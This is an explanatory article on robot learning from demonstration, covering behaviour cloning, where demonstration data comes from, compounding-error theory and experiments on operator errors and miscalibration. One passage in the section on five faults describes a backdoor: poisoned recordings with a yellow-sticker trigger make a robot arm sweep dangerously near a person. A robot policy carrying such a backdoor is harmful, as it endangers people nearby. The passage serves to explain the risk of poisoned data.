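# Robots that learn from flawed, unsafe or malicious demonstrations

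## How robots learn from demonstrations and how a demonstration can be bad

Learning from demonstration programs a robot by showing it a task instead of writing out its motions. A person performs the task many times while a computer records it, and a neural network is trained on the recordings until the robot can do the task alone. Most general-purpose robots now acquire their skills this way. The recordings come from university laboratories, large facilities staffed by hired operators, and people who film their own housework. A robot trained on them can learn the demonstrators' mistakes and personal habits, unnoticed coincidences in the recordings, and anything a hostile contributor deliberately added.

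### From the operator's hands to a policy

Suppose a robot arm has to move a block from a table to a bin. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, uses nearly the same task, with a Lego block, to teach beginners in *Getting Started with Real-World Robots*. An operator steers the arm by teleoperation, which means remote control through a headset, hand controllers or a second arm whose joints the robot's joints follow. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that while the operator steers, a computer stores the robot's state (chiefly its joint readings) together with images from cameras, which are often mounted on the robot.

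Robotics Center's *Camera Setup*, a tutorial for a six-joint arm, lists fields of the file that stores a demonstration. Each time step has an image from a camera above the table, an optional one from a camera on the wrist, a timestamp, and an action, which here is the six joint positions the operator commanded. A line of text gives the instruction, such as "Pick up the red cube and place it in the bin". The commanded positions differ a little from the measured ones because the arm lags behind its commands and because a gripper commanded to close fully stops when it meets an object. None of these fields records who the operator was or why they moved as they did.

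A demonstration is one complete recording, which the tutorials call an episode. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second recording of moving a block contains 300 pairs of observation and action. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the manual for its robot-learning software, suggests recording at least 50 episodes to start with, ten for each location of the object. Fifty episodes of that length would give the robot about 15,000 pairs to learn from.

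What it learns is a policy, the function that turns what the robot senses, and often an instruction, into actions. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get one, and the simplest member of the wider family of methods known as imitation learning. The training program feeds the network a recorded observation, compares the network's output with what the operator did at that moment, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In one line, training looks for the network settings θ that minimise the loss

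L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ, ℓᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where π_θ is the policy, oᵢ the observation at recorded moment i, ℓᵢ the instruction, aᵢ the operator's action, and N the number of moments. The loss is the average squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. Many current policies measure the difference in another way, one that lets the network represent several plausible actions instead of a single best guess, but the target is still the recorded action.

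The formula has no term for whether the block reached the bin or how close the arm came to somebody's hand. Every time step counts equally, so a long fumble affects the loss more than a quick, clean grasp. A robot with a small loss can still perform badly, because small errors can carry the arm into positions that no operator recorded, where its next errors tend to be larger. This is called compounding error.

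A policy for one block and one bin can be a small network. General-purpose robots more often use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large policy that starts from a network already trained on images and text and outputs robot actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes such policies as connecting visual and linguistic knowledge to action, which should let a robot find "the red block" without a separate program for recognizing red. *PACE* (2026), a paper on how robots execute planned actions, cites a series of these models, from RT-2 in 2023 through OpenVLA and π0 in 2024 to SmolVLA in 2025.

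Many of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before it uses a new camera image. Researchers are still working out why this helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) addresses that question. Chunking can also delay corrections. If a chunk contains 50 actions and the arm executes 50 a second, a fault in the chunk can continue for up to a second before the policy can correct it using a new image.

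Robot models are usually pretrained on broad data from many tasks, then fine-tuned on a smaller set for a particular task or robot. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video with action labels. According to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), the same pipeline also needed matched human and robot demonstrations and further training on robot data. Bad demonstrations can enter at either stage. One careless operator contributes a tiny share of the pretraining data, but five careless episodes make up a tenth of a 50-episode fine-tuning set.

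Researchers usually judge a trained policy by its success rate, the share of rollouts (attempts by the trained robot) that reach the goal. Tests on physical robots often use few rollouts. If the block lands in the bin in 18 of 20 rollouts, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The success rate also depends only on where the block ends up, not on how the robot moved it there.

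### Five faults that leave the block in the bin

Five different faults can get past the obvious test for the 50 recordings, which is to keep only those that end with the block in the bin. Robotics Center's tutorial recommends something close to this test, telling beginners to record only complete tasks.

A demonstration can be bad simply because the operator is clumsy. The gripper might close beside the block, open, close again, wait while the operator adjusts the headset, and carry the block to the bin by a detour. The robot learns to imitate all of this. The wait can leave the robot stuck, because it pairs that camera image with the action "hold still", and a robot that holds still keeps receiving the same image. An operator in Beijing who teaches robots to fold towels described similar habits in TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a set of interviews with data collectors. The operator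 sometimes accidentally pinched the gripper on empty air, and the trained model's gripper later twitched. Some colleagues held the arms above the prescribed starting position, and the robot started high too. This is one worker's impression, and no comparison model was trained without the habits, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't show how often it happens.

An operator can also act on something the robot cannot sense. For example, an operator standing beside the table may see that the block has slid behind the bin, out of view of both cameras, and steer the robot straight to it. Gao and colleagues note that an image can give evidence of an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. An operator who knows that one of two identical-looking blocks is heavy may grip it differently. The file then pairs nearly identical observations with different actions, and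 the squared loss is smallest when the policy predicts the average of those actions, which may suit neither block. A good rule of thumb from Hugging Face is that the operator should be able to do the task from the camera images alone, but the finished file does not show whether the operator followed it.

An accidental cue, or shortcut, is extra information that lets the policy match the recordings without learning the task. If the block starts in the same place every time, the policy can replay one motion and ignore the block. If the operator recorded the left-hand positions in the morning and the right-hand ones under a lamp in the evening, the image's brightness predicts which way to reach. Common advice to beginners makes shortcuts more likely, though it is reasonable for getting a robot to move at all. Robotics Center recommends placing objects within a centimetre of the same spot in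 every episode, because variation requires more data. Hugging Face does vary the location, but recommends fixed cameras and consistent grasping until the first policy works. Watching recordings one at a time will not reveal shortcuts, because each recording may be faultless and the coincidence exists only across the set.

A demonstration can also complete the task unsafely. A confident operator might swing the block past a colleague's face, or press it against the table hard enough to leave a dent, and still drop it neatly into the bin. Because this episode is shorter than the others, a filter that favours speed would rank it near the top. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, and list it separately from robustness and efficiency. Whether a demonstration is unsafe depends on the limits set for speed, force or distance, but a file of joint positions and images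 doesn't contain those limits, and the images may not show the colleague.

The remaining fault is deliberate. A contributor supplies recordings in which the arm usually behaves normally. In a few of them, though, a yellow sticker lies on the table, and the arm sweeps low and fast across the side where a person would stand before it delivers the block. A policy trained on these recordings may pass every test in which no yellow sticker appears. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, the sticker is its trigger, and adding such recordings is data poisoning. The example is malicious because of the contributor's purpose, though the recording can look just like one made by a careless operator.

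*The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort these faults. It judges a robot recording by how fully and accurately the sensors captured the event, including its provenance, and by how good the physical act was, including its safety. Clumsiness and danger are faults of the act. A block that the cameras miss is a gap in what the sensors captured, and an unknown contributor is a gap in provenance. The shortcut fits neither heading well, because it belongs to a collection of episodes and not to any single one. The paper adds that a recording of a failed attempt can be valuable when the data show how and why it failed. That holds for training methods that use the outcome, but plain behaviour cloning would copy the failure.

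### Who supplies demonstrations in 2026

Looking at the outcome is therefore not enough, and a buyer who wants to look further has to know who made the recording and how. This is easiest to find out in a laboratory, where the researcher can often ask the operator directly. Even there, much of the data is wasted. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training, partly because remote control is awkward and often gives the operator no sense of touch.

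Laboratories cannot produce enough demonstrations for large models, so specialised factories now produce more. Chinese local governments have reportedly set up dozens of robot training centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes one in Beijing that covers 10,000 square metres and reproduces 16 work settings at full scale. In Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, Xia Hualin, who runs the data facility of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, said the facility had more than 150 robotic systems and had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients. Robot makers interviewed for the same article said the quality of the data they get from data companies is inconsistent.

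Teleoperation often costs hundreds of dollars an hour, by the estimate in Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. A person with a camera on their head is far cheaper. In India a woman who films herself slicing mangoes earns just over two dollars per hour of video, as Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) found. Crowdsourcing platforms now recruit such people in very large numbers, and most of the growth figures come from the companies that sell the result:

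- Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, told Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that its network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of beta testing, and that it aims for over ten million by March 2027.
- Yao Maoqing, chief executive of Maniformer, a subsidiary of the robot maker AgiBot, told Peng (彭, 2026), in *机器人，吃不了“粗粮”*, that a customer asked for 200,000 hours at the end of 2025, that quite a few companies asked for a million in 2026, and that some now talk of ten million.
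- The retailer JD.com plans to generate ten million hours within two years and eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers, as the news site Rest of World reported.

It is unclear whether robots need that much data. Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), an account of an industry panel, reports that nobody can yet verify or refute the million-hour target, and that the figure is often just converted from the amount of text used to train language models. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach was "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven".

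Open community hubs are the remaining source. In Hugging Face's recording software, pressing Escape once ends the session, encodes the video and uploads the dataset. Companies also publish on these hubs. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes a release from the chipmaker's internal stock of a million hours. How well a dataset is documented depends on the contributor. Humaid Tech's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a much smaller set, comes with a warning that a model generated its labels and no human verified them.

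Volume alone makes quality hard to check. Yao told Peng that leading customers want 50,000 to 100,000 hours delivered every week. Watching 50,000 hours at normal speed would take 1,250 people working 40-hour weeks, so a supplier has to either hire reviewers on that scale or rely on samples and automatic checks. Collectors interviewed by TMTPost said reviews looked mainly at lighting, picture quality, whether the hands were in frame and whether the motion met the rules. One of them, a student earning 120 yuan (about $17) a day, had to produce three valid hours per shift with 85% accuracy, and noticed that some people's sloppy movements passed anyway. An unnamed expert cited by EconoTimes says preparing footage for training costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour, while capturing it costs about 100 yuan. A supplier under price pressure can therefore save the most on preparation, the stage where someone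 might catch a fault.

The origin of a demonstration is even harder to trace, because several intermediaries may stand between the demonstrator and the robot. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that Instawork, a staffing platform with over seven million workers in its network, records market vendors in Bengaluru. Memories.ai says its customers include three of the top five AI laboratories but declined to name them to Shao, citing non-disclosure agreements, so an outsider cannot connect a given robot with the people it learned from. The open dataset *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of recordings, an average of about seven hours per worker, which implies some 14,000 demonstrators.

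Demonstrators do not always know or accept what their demonstrations are for. *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (The India Forum, 2026) describes a garment factory outside Delhi where managers told tailors that their head cameras would show clients the quality of the work. The tailors suspected AI training, so they pried the cameras open and viewed the memory cards on their phones. They wanted to find out what the cameras recorded, but anyone who can remove a memory card can also change the recordings on it.

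Some buyers have responded by getting more involved in how the data is collected. Zhu Xing, chief executive of Robbyant, the robotics company of China's Ant Group, told Peng that the company has bought little ready-made data since early 2025. Instead, it specifies what suppliers should record and receives the data continuously so that it can see problems early. Zhu also said that some models trained on three to five times as much data as others do worse on certain tasks, which he blamed on badly unbalanced data. Peng's article likens repetitive, low-quality data to poisoning, though no attacker is involved. Only a company that can dictate terms to its suppliers can control data collection this way. Someone who downloads a dataset from an open hub gets the files and whatever description the uploader wrote.

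## What theory predicts when the teacher makes mistakes

Behaviour cloning has roughly predictable results, even when the demonstrations come from strangers. Given enough data, the robot behaves like a blend of everyone who contributed and repeats their mistakes about as often as they made them.

### A blend of all the demonstrators

Suppose demonstrator k follows a policy πₖ, and wₖ(o) is the share of the recordings of observation o that came from demonstrator k. The actions recorded at o then follow the distribution

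π_mix(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ(o) πₖ(a | o)

Many training programs use logarithmic loss, which penalises a network more the less probability it gave to the recorded action. This loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of π_mix. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove for a single demonstrator that cloning with this loss converges to whatever policy produced the data, as long as the network can represent that policy. The result holds even if the demonstrator performs badly.

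Each contributor's share of the blend depends on the observation, which matters for poisoning. The contributor who planted the yellow sticker may have supplied only 1% of the dataset but every image with a sticker in it, so the blend consists of that contributor's behavior alone whenever the sticker appears.

If a task has 50 decision points and 10% of the recorded actions at each point are errors, a policy that samples from what it learned will make at least one error in 99.5% of its runs (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). At an error rate of 1%, the figure is 39.5%. Both figures assume that errors at different points are independent. An error does not always make the run fail. An operator who fumbled a grasp and tried again still delivered the block, and the robot may copy the second attempt along with the first.

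Cloning can make errors independent even when they were not independent in the data. Suppose nine operators out of ten never err, and the tenth errs at every decision point in ways that do not show in the next image. Nine recordings in ten are then perfect. But a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell whose recording it is continuing, unless some cue such as the lighting identifies the operator. It therefore has a separate 10% chance of error at each point, and only 0.5% of its 50-point runs are perfect. The recordings and the policy's runs both average five errors, but the policy's errors are spread over nearly all its runs. Predicting actions in chunks reduces this effect. If each chunk covers ten decision points, the policy chooses only five times per run, and 59% of its runs are perfect.

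A policy that always takes the most common action makes no errors in this example, because the right action makes up 90% of the recorded actions at every point. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, use a condition that shows when this policy works. Let η be the error rate, and let ρ be the largest share of the errors that falls on any one action. The right action then has probability at least 1 − η and each wrong one at most ηρ, so the right action is the most common whenever η(1 + ρ) < 1. Errors are therefore much more harmful when demonstrators make the same ones than when they err at random. If the errors are spread evenly over ten actions, the policy works until about 90% of the recorded actions are errors, but if everyone who errs takes the same wrong action, it fails at 50%.

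Robot arms complicate this because joint positions are continuous and two recorded actions are almost never identical, so there may be no single most common action to take. Training with squared loss pushes the robot towards the mean action, which can be worse than anything a demonstrator did. Suppose an obstacle 20 cm wide stands in the way, and half the operators swing 20 cm to the left of its centre while the other half swing 20 cm to the right. The mean path hits the centre of the obstacle, even though every operator did the task well. With a split of 70 to 30, the mean path is 8 cm left of centre and still hits the obstacle. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) uses a simulated task of this kind, with demonstrations on both sides of an obstacle.

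The usual solution is a network that can represent several distinct actions, so it can commit to one side. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them into an action. But such a network can also represent a bad route alongside a good one, and if it samples between them, the 99.5% calculation applies again. Belkhale and colleagues found that noisy demonstrations hurt Transformers in much the same way, even though Transformers are more expressive than the simple networks in their main tests.

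### How small errors grow

So far the robot has reproduced its data perfectly, which no trained network does. Writing J for the expected score on a task, the robot's total shortfall splits into two parts:

J(ideal) − J(robot) = [J(ideal) − J(demonstrators)] + [J(demonstrators) − J(robot)]

More data of the same quality shrinks the second bracket and leaves the first alone. Most of the classical theory concerns the second bracket.

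Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding error can make the gap between the robot and the demonstrator grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the probability that the robot departs from the demonstrator's action in a situation the demonstrator encountered. Each of the H steps has at most an ε chance of being the first departure, after which up to H steps may go wrong. The robot therefore makes at most H²ε more mistakes than the demonstrator on average. With 50 steps and ε at 0.1%, the bound is 2.5 extra mistakes per run, compared with 0.05 if the robot always recovered immediately. With 500 steps, it is 250 compared with 0.5. Some tasks do show quadratic growth, so no bound that grows more slowly holds for every task.

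One remedy is to collect data in the situations the robot's own errors lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm that does this, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the robot reached. The program adds these pairs to the dataset and retrains on all of it. After enough rounds, the extra cost falls to roughly uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only linearly with H. If the block has rolled off the table, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee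 is no better than before.

Belkhale and colleagues point out that DAgger's random switching of control between person and robot can feel unnatural and make the person's actions noisier. DAgger also acts only on the second bracket. An operator who always lifts the arm too high will also lift it too high when correcting the robot.

For years the quadratic bound was a main argument for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues weakened that argument by analysing logarithmic loss instead of a count of mismatched actions. Their proof considers whether the robot departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. A run then counts once, however long it is, and costs at most R, the highest total score. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they obtain

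J(demonstrator) − J(robot) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the network could express, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound no longer depends on H, but only under three conditions. The network must be able to express the demonstrator's policy. The same network must be used at every step, so that |Π| does not grow with H. R must also stay fixed as H grows, as it does when the robot scores one point for putting a block in the bin rather than one point per step.

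Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. Longer runs did not noticeably widen the gap between robot and demonstrator in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did widen the gap in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated policy.

### Where robots break the assumptions

Human operators do not always act the same way in the same situation. When demonstrators vary like this, the gap in Foster and colleagues' analysis shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for consistent demonstrators. If the robot is also scored at every step, the number of demonstrations it needs can again grow with H².

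An operator who glances behind the bin breaks another condition, because no network given only camera images can express that operator's policy. Foster and colleagues show that under one natural measure of this mismatch, the resulting loss in performance is multiplied by H once more.

Continuous actions cause the most serious difficulty. A game-playing program can press exactly the button its teacher pressed, but an arm that should move 10 mm will move 9.9 or 10.1, so it departs slightly from the demonstrator at nearly every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with H, even when the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof constructs two systems that the learner has too little data to tell apart.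 The demonstrator's way of steering each one destabilises the other, so whichever policy the learner picks, small errors grow in at least one of them.

The exponential result applies to policies that compute a single smooth action from the current state, with or without some fixed random noise. Action chunks and diffusion policies can avoid exponential error growth, and both reduced the accumulated error in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations. But if the physical system is itself unstable, there are cases in which every method that learns only from recordings fails. These are worst-case results, and the errors of Foster and colleagues' walking figure did not grow with the horizon, even though it also had continuous actions.

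Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, note that outside disturbances and errors in the model of the robot's physics can push even a perfect copy of the teacher into situations unlike its training data. A separate problem is that a larger score R requires more demonstrations. If the penalty for hitting somebody's hand is a thousand times the penalty for missing the bin, R is about a thousand times larger, and the same absolute guarantee takes about a thousand times as many demonstrations.

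### When noise helps

If robots fail because they reach situations no one demonstrated, a demonstration that goes slightly wrong could be more useful than a flawless one. Belkhale and colleagues make this idea precise with two measures. *Action divergence* is the distance between the learned policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same situation. *Transition diversity* is how much the next situation varies when the demonstrator takes the same action in the same situation, for instance if the block slips or something jolts the arm.

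They relate action divergence to the drift between the situations the robot visits (ρ_A) and those the demonstrator visited (ρ_E):

D(ρ_A, ρ_E) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) · E[D(π_A, π_E)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The sum runs over steps t = 0 to H − 1, and E averages over the situations the robot reaches at step t. In a 50-step task, a departure at the first step weighs 50 times as much as one at the last. Consistent operators keep the divergence low because they are easier to match. Transition diversity helps by widening the range of situations in which the robot has seen what to do.

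The effect of noise on what a robot learns depends on where the noise enters. If something knocks the arm off course and the operator steers it back, the recording pairs an off-course image with a correction, which is what a drifting robot needs. If the operator's own hand slips, the recording also includes the slip, and the robot learns that along with the correction.

Belkhale and colleagues added each sort of noise to scripted demonstrations in which a simulated arm puts a square nut on a peg. Noise in the physics raised the trained policy's success until it spread the demonstrations too thinly. Noise in the demonstrator's actions, adjusted to cover the same range of situations, was only moderately worse with 200 demonstrations but much worse with 50. With plenty of data, the policy could average the random slips away. The same averaging that sends a robot into an obstacle was useful here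 because the slips were equally likely in every direction, which is often not true of people's slips.

Later theory supports deliberately adding noise to demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives bounds that, under mild conditions, no longer depend on task length once the policy imitates noise-injected demonstrations accurately enough. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly find that plain behavior cloning avoids severe compounding errors if the demonstrations are smooth, keep the system stable and cover a wide enough range of possible situations.

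The two measures are harder to apply to human data. For the same nut-and-peg task, Belkhale and colleagues compared 100 demonstrations from better operators with 100 from worse ones. Policies trained on the two sets succeeded 36% and 2% of the time, yet the operators' actions had almost the same measured variance (0.062 and 0.061). The worse operators had grasped different parts of the nut, and Belkhale and colleagues suspect that measuring variance one step at a time misses this. The definition itself is also limited, because it rates a dataset by how closely the robot will stay to its demonstrators. An operator who makes the same mistake every time can therefore supply data that is excellent by this definition.

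### Doing better than the teacher

Buyers of demonstrations want what the operators meant to do, without the slips. Sriraman and colleagues ask how much data it takes to recover this. In their model, the teacher follows the intended policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to an error distribution ν:

π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν

Ordinary cloning converges to π_η, so the learner copies the teacher's slips too. Even if the learner is given η and ν exactly and corrects for them, the number of recordings required can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2). With a 10% error rate, this factor is about 240 for 50 steps and more than a billion for 200 steps. The growth becomes exponential once the teacher makes more than about one error per run.

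Taking the most common action seemed to solve this problem earlier, but only because every decision point had plenty of recordings. Suppose instead that any mistake takes the arm off the intended path for good. If the teacher has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each decision, only about six of 1,000 recordings reach the fiftieth decision point on that path. The robot then has almost nothing to learn from at a point it would reach on a flawless run.

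Asking the same error-prone teacher for advice during the robot's own attempts removes the exponential growth, because the robot can stay on the correct path and collect fresh answers there. In a test on chains of additions, Sriraman and colleagues trained a small language model with a teacher that had a 20% chance of error at each step and produced only random output after its first error. Cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions. Standard interactive training, in which the student samples its actions, also failed. The student reached perfect accuracy when it always took its most probable action while the teacher advised. Nobody has shown this on a robot with a human teacher, whose errors come in bursts, from fatigue or confusion, rather than independently at each step.

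All this takes for granted that the intended policy can be recovered in principle. Often it can't, for reasons that have nothing to do with the amount of data. Suppose 60% of operators lift the block high on its way to the bin and 40% slide it low. Perhaps the low path is correct, and a badly adjusted headset makes most people lift. Or perhaps the high path is correct, and 40% of people cut corners. The argument then runs as follows:

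1. The training method receives the recordings and nothing else, so its result depends only on them.
2. Both stories produce the same recordings in the same proportions.
3. The method therefore chooses the high path with the same probability, q, in both.
4. The correct path differs between the stories.

So the method errs with probability q if the low path is correct and 1 − q if the high path is, and one of these is at least 50%. More recordings would not solve this, because they would contain the same 60 to 40 split. Sriraman and colleagues give a formal example of this problem.

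Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute, so avoiding the conclusion requires denying one of the first two premises. The first is false if the learner also has outside information, such as labels for bad actions, a reward for good outcomes, or the small set of verified demonstrations that the guarantee in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) depends on. The second is false if we can assume that errors are always in the minority, which rules out the headset story. Sriraman and colleagues deny the second premise when η and ν are unknown. They assume that the intended policy never varies and that errors are rare or scattered enough for the intended action to be the most common. This assumption is reasonable for typing errors but risky for operators who all learned from the same supervisor, because they may share the same mistakes.

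People can tell without a label that dropping a glass is a mistake, but only because they know from outside the recordings that people want their glasses whole. A VLA model may have learned some of this from images and text, though experiments would have to test whether it affects the robot's movements. General knowledge is less help with the Beijing operators who held the robot's arms above the prescribed starting position. A raised arm does not look wrong, and if most operators on the shift raised it, the most common action would be wrong too. Somebody would have to check the recordings against the written instructions.

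## Experiments that add operator errors to the training data

When researchers add the errors to the recordings themselves, they know which demonstrations are faulty and can measure what a robot does after learning from them. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team did this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), using physical two-armed robots and π0.5, a successor to the VLA model π0.

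Maniformer sells demonstrations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful collection matters. The company has gathered more than 200,000 hours of robot data, but the experiments on faulty data were small. In the detour and calibration tests, the team fine-tuned each copy of π0.5 on 100 demonstrations.

### Detours and pauses

In the detour experiment, the right arm picks up a block and puts it down, and then the left arm does the same. The team made four training sets of 100 demonstrations each, with pauses and detours in 0, 20, 50 or 80 of them. The wrist's path in the recordings with pauses and detours was 33% longer on average than in the clean ones. Their jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about 1.8 times as high, which means the motion was more abrupt.

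| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk of the trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

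From the first set of demonstrations to the last, the average demonstrated path grew by 0.215 m and the policy's by 0.194 m. The policy reproduced about 90% of the added distance, roughly what one would expect if it blended its demonstrators' motions, but only about 45% of the added jerk. It also took 29% longer to finish, and nearly half of that delay had already appeared with 20% detours. Some of the extra path had another cause, because even the policy trained on clean data moved its wrist 0.11 m further than its demonstrators did.

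Part of the gap between 90% and 45% arises because the two figures measure different things. If a hand moves back and forth with amplitude A, f times a second, its peak jerk is A(2πf)³. A 10 cm swing that takes four seconds has a peak jerk of about 0.4 m/s³, while a 1 mm tremor at five cycles a second reaches about 31 m/s³. A policy that averaged away the tremor would therefore lose nearly all the jerk but hardly any of the path.

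Detours are probably easier to learn, too. Once the arm is 10 cm off the direct route, the camera image shows it there, and the recordings that pass through that position continue the detour. A twitch comes at a different moment in each recording, so the image just before it does little to predict it. The Maniformer team measured the difference between path and jerk but did not test this explanation.

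The policy may also create jerk of its own. π0.5 outputs action chunks, and the team measured how much the velocity jumps where one chunk ends and the next begins. Relative to the old velocity, the jump rose from 0.36 with clean data to 0.58 with 20% detours and 0.78 with 80%. At 20%, average jerk had barely changed. The team suspects that successive chunks don't match because pauses and corrections pair the same situation with several different actions. Long pauses did not become steadily more common as the share of detours rose, but speed peaks per metre of path went from 10.8 to 19.1. The robot seems to have learned stop-and-go movement from some of the operators' hesitation.

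A filter that scored only smoothness would therefore miss most of the wasted motion. The results are means from one task, without confidence intervals, and the team acknowledges that some of its experiments used a single training run. But path length rose steadily across four separately trained policies, so the main trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The measures cover motion and time and don't show whether detours also make the robot fail more often.

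### Joint angles that do not match

A recording can be wrong even if the operator moves perfectly. A robot measures each joint's angle from a zero position, so two robots in the same pose record different angles if their zero positions differ. Recordings pooled from many robots will contain such differences, which are not visible in the video.

The Maniformer team imitated this fault by adding fixed offsets to the 14 recorded joint angles. In the test task, the left arm takes a test tube from a rack and hands it to the right arm, which inserts it into another rack. The team ran 30 trials for each training set and reported success in the handover and insertion, which demand the most precision:

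- With 100 correctly calibrated demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 63.3% of trials.
- With 25 correct demonstrations and 75 with offsets that leaned in one direction, it succeeded in 66.7%.
- With offsets like these in all 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 26.7%.
- With offsets in all 100 that cancelled out on average, it succeeded in 20%.

The 25 correct demonstrations made a difference of 40 points (95% confidence interval about 15 to 59). The last set shows that a correct average is not enough, because the offsets summed to zero across the dataset but no single recording matched the robot that had to do the task.

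These policies tolerated bad readings partly because of how the team represented actions. It trained them to predict the change in each joint angle, and a constant offset b drops out of a change:

(qₜ₊₁ + b) − (qₜ + b) = qₜ₊₁ − qₜ

Only the robot's measurement of its own pose was wrong, and the team believes the policy compensated by relying more on the cameras. If the recordings instead store each action as a target angle, the same image may be paired with 30° on one robot and 34° on another, which gives the policy contradictory examples. The beginners' tutorial described earlier stores target angles, so the reassuring 66.7% result may not apply there.

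The team did not report results for a policy trained on the 25 correct demonstrations alone, so it is unclear whether the other 75 helped, had no effect or did slight harm. Thirty trials are also too few to rule out a moderate loss from mixing. A study would need nearly 400 trials per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55%.

The result was much clearer when the deployed robot had a different zero calibration from the robots in the recordings. All 30 trials failed, so the robot's true success rate with this mismatch was probably below 12%. An engineer can check for the mismatch by moving the robot to a reference pose and reading the joint angles, which takes far less work than inspecting an archive of old recordings.

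### How the controls create the errors

Careless operators are only one source of detours. The Maniformer team traces many of them to the equipment, beginning with delay. Its formula for the time between a command and the operator's view of the result is

T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max(Tᵢ) + T_video

T_ctrl is the time the command takes to reach the robot, T_proc is the processing time, Tᵢ is the response time of body part i, and T_video is the time the picture takes to come back. The formula uses the maximum Tᵢ because the parts move simultaneously and the operator must wait for the slowest.

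The team measured how delay affected completion time in a simulation where operators steered a robot's hand to a target, with ten trials per condition. For a 2 cm target, the average time was about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds added. When the video is late, the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, stops to see where the arm really is, and steers back. The recorded demonstration then contains an overshoot, a pause and a reversal. Engineers can easily overlook the source of the delay, because some of the smoothing filters that the team examined needed less than 0.01 milliseconds of computation but made the motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds at certain frequencies.

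Switching between modes also causes pauses. If an operator uses one pair of hand controllers to move a robot's mobile base, waist, head and two arms in turn, the arms stand still while the base moves. The team timed operators as they picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot. The median time over 30 trials was 35.7 seconds when operators controlled every part with the hand controllers, 26.7 seconds when software positioned the waist, and 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset also steered the base and head.

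Operators also make corrections when the robot is in contact with objects. A door handle moves in an arc around the hinge, and a robot that rigidly tracks its commanded positions pulls against that arc until the operator adjusts the command. An experienced operator opened the door in 83.3% of 30 trials with rigid control and in 100% when the robot could yield to contact. On representative attempts, the peak force was 120.5 newtons with rigid control and 34.6 newtons with yielding control. By the team's count, 18.5% of 207,030 hours of its recordings involve tasks that clearly need yielding control.

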